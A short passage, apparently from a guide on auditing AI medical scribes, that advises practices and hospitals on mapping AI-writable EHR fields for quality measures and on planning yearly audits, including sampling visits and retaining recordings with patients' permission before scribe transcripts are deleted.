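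For a small practice with one scribe and a few measures, a yearly audit and a one-page list of the AI-writable fields are probably enough. A hospital has more reason to keep a full map, at least for the eCQMs it must report. It can save time by rechecking only the affected rows when a measure, the EHR or an AI tool changes, instead of reviewing the whole map on fixed dates.

The clinic has to plan the audit before the year begins. Some AI scribes delete their transcripts after 48 hours, so an auditor who picks charts in December will have nothing to compare most of them with. The clinic could choose visits at random throughout the year and, with the patients' permission, save the recordings of those visits until someone has checked them.
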